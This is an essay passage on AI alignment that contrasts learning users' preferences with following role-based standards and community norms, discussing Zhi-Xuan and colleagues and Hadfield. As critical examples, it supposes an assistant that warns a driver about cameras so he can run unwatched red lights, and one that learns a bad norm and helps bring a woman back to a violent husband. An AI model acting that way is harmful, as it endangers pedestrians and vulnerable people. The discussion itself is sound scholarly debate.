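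If the driver stops at red lights only because he fears a fine, an assistant that served this motive would warn him about cameras and let him run the lights that have none. The people on the crossing also have a stake in whether he stops, but his utility function might not include them at all.

People sometimes act from motives they would rather not have. Suppose a man gives his relatives part of his wages every month because they threaten him. An assistant that correctly identified his fear might make sure the payments were never late, but he would probably rather have help stopping the threats. His behaviour shows that he wants to avoid the sanction. The assistant still has to work out whether to help him comply with the demand, escape it or challenge it.

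### Learning preferences or following standards

AI systems still have good reason to learn people's preferences. People want different things, and they usually know more about their own lives than the designer of an AI system does. An assistant cannot work out from a general standard whether its user would be happier in a quiet job or a demanding one. A system that ignored what people wanted could easily become paternalistic and too sure of its own judgment.

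On this view, errors are a reason to improve the inference. Designers can model known biases, learn others from tasks with known rewards, and have the system ask when it is unsure. They can also refuse to count antisocial preferences. The approach seems to work well when a task is narrow and its purpose is uncontroversial, as when researchers used Google Maps trips to learn which routes to recommend.

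Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach, which they call preferentist, has the wrong target. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another. But a utility function ranks everything on a single scale, and people may have no such ranking. Suppose a woman can't decide between taking a job abroad and staying to care for her father. If a program forces her to choose repeatedly, she may pick each option half the time, and the Boltzmann rule will assign them equal value. Adding 100 euros to the salary should then make her prefer the job, but it probably won't, because she was never indifferent between them.

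They also point out that expected utility theory sets no standard for which preferences are acceptable, so the spiteful woman can count as perfectly rational. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. The system in the driver's car would then stop at every red light, and nobody would have to find out whether he stops out of respect for the rule.

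A utility function can include norms, as Krupka and Weber's does. But their function lets a large enough benefit outweigh inappropriateness, so an assistant that copied it would run a red light if its user was late enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standards could forbid this even when the user would prefer it.

Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, goes further and rejects the idea that values are data developers can extract from people's heads. In her account, groups create shared judgements about what is acceptable through institutions, from courts to ordinary conversations about who left the milk out. These judgements change, so she doesn't think a fixed list of rules or a written constitution is enough. An AI system needs what she calls normative competence, the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what its members accept. She gives the example of an artist asked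 to draw German soldiers from 1943. A competent artist would know what was appropriate or ask about the purpose, whereas a system with a fixed rule against drawing only white men may produce something absurd.

Hadfield recommends paying attention to what people punish, and her laboratory is testing whether this helps artificial agents to join a new group. But norms also have to be inferred from behaviour, and the evidence can be just as ambiguous. An agent that watched only which drivers got fined might conclude that the norm is to stop at lights with cameras. Hadfield can answer that communities have authoritative sources, such as a traffic code that covers every light. But many norms have no such source, and people who punish someone may be settling a grudge rather than enforcing a norm.

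A more serious objection is that a community's norms can be bad. Hadfield uses "normative" only for a system that labels actions as acceptable or unacceptable, and a group may label it unacceptable for a woman to leave a violent husband. An AI system that had learned this norm perfectly might help to bring her back. This objection applies less to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues because they want standards that everyone affected, including the woman, could agree to. But finding out what she could agree to requires knowing what she wants and why, so her preferences are still needed as evidence.

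Standards are most useful where one person's choices affect others, and they leave many private choices open. An assistant could follow every traffic law and still have to decide whether to help the ninety-year-old smoker buy cigarettes. A good assistant should respect his choices and also care about his health, but it can't tell from the standard alone which matters more when he has only a few months to live. It would have to ask him, preferably without his sister present.
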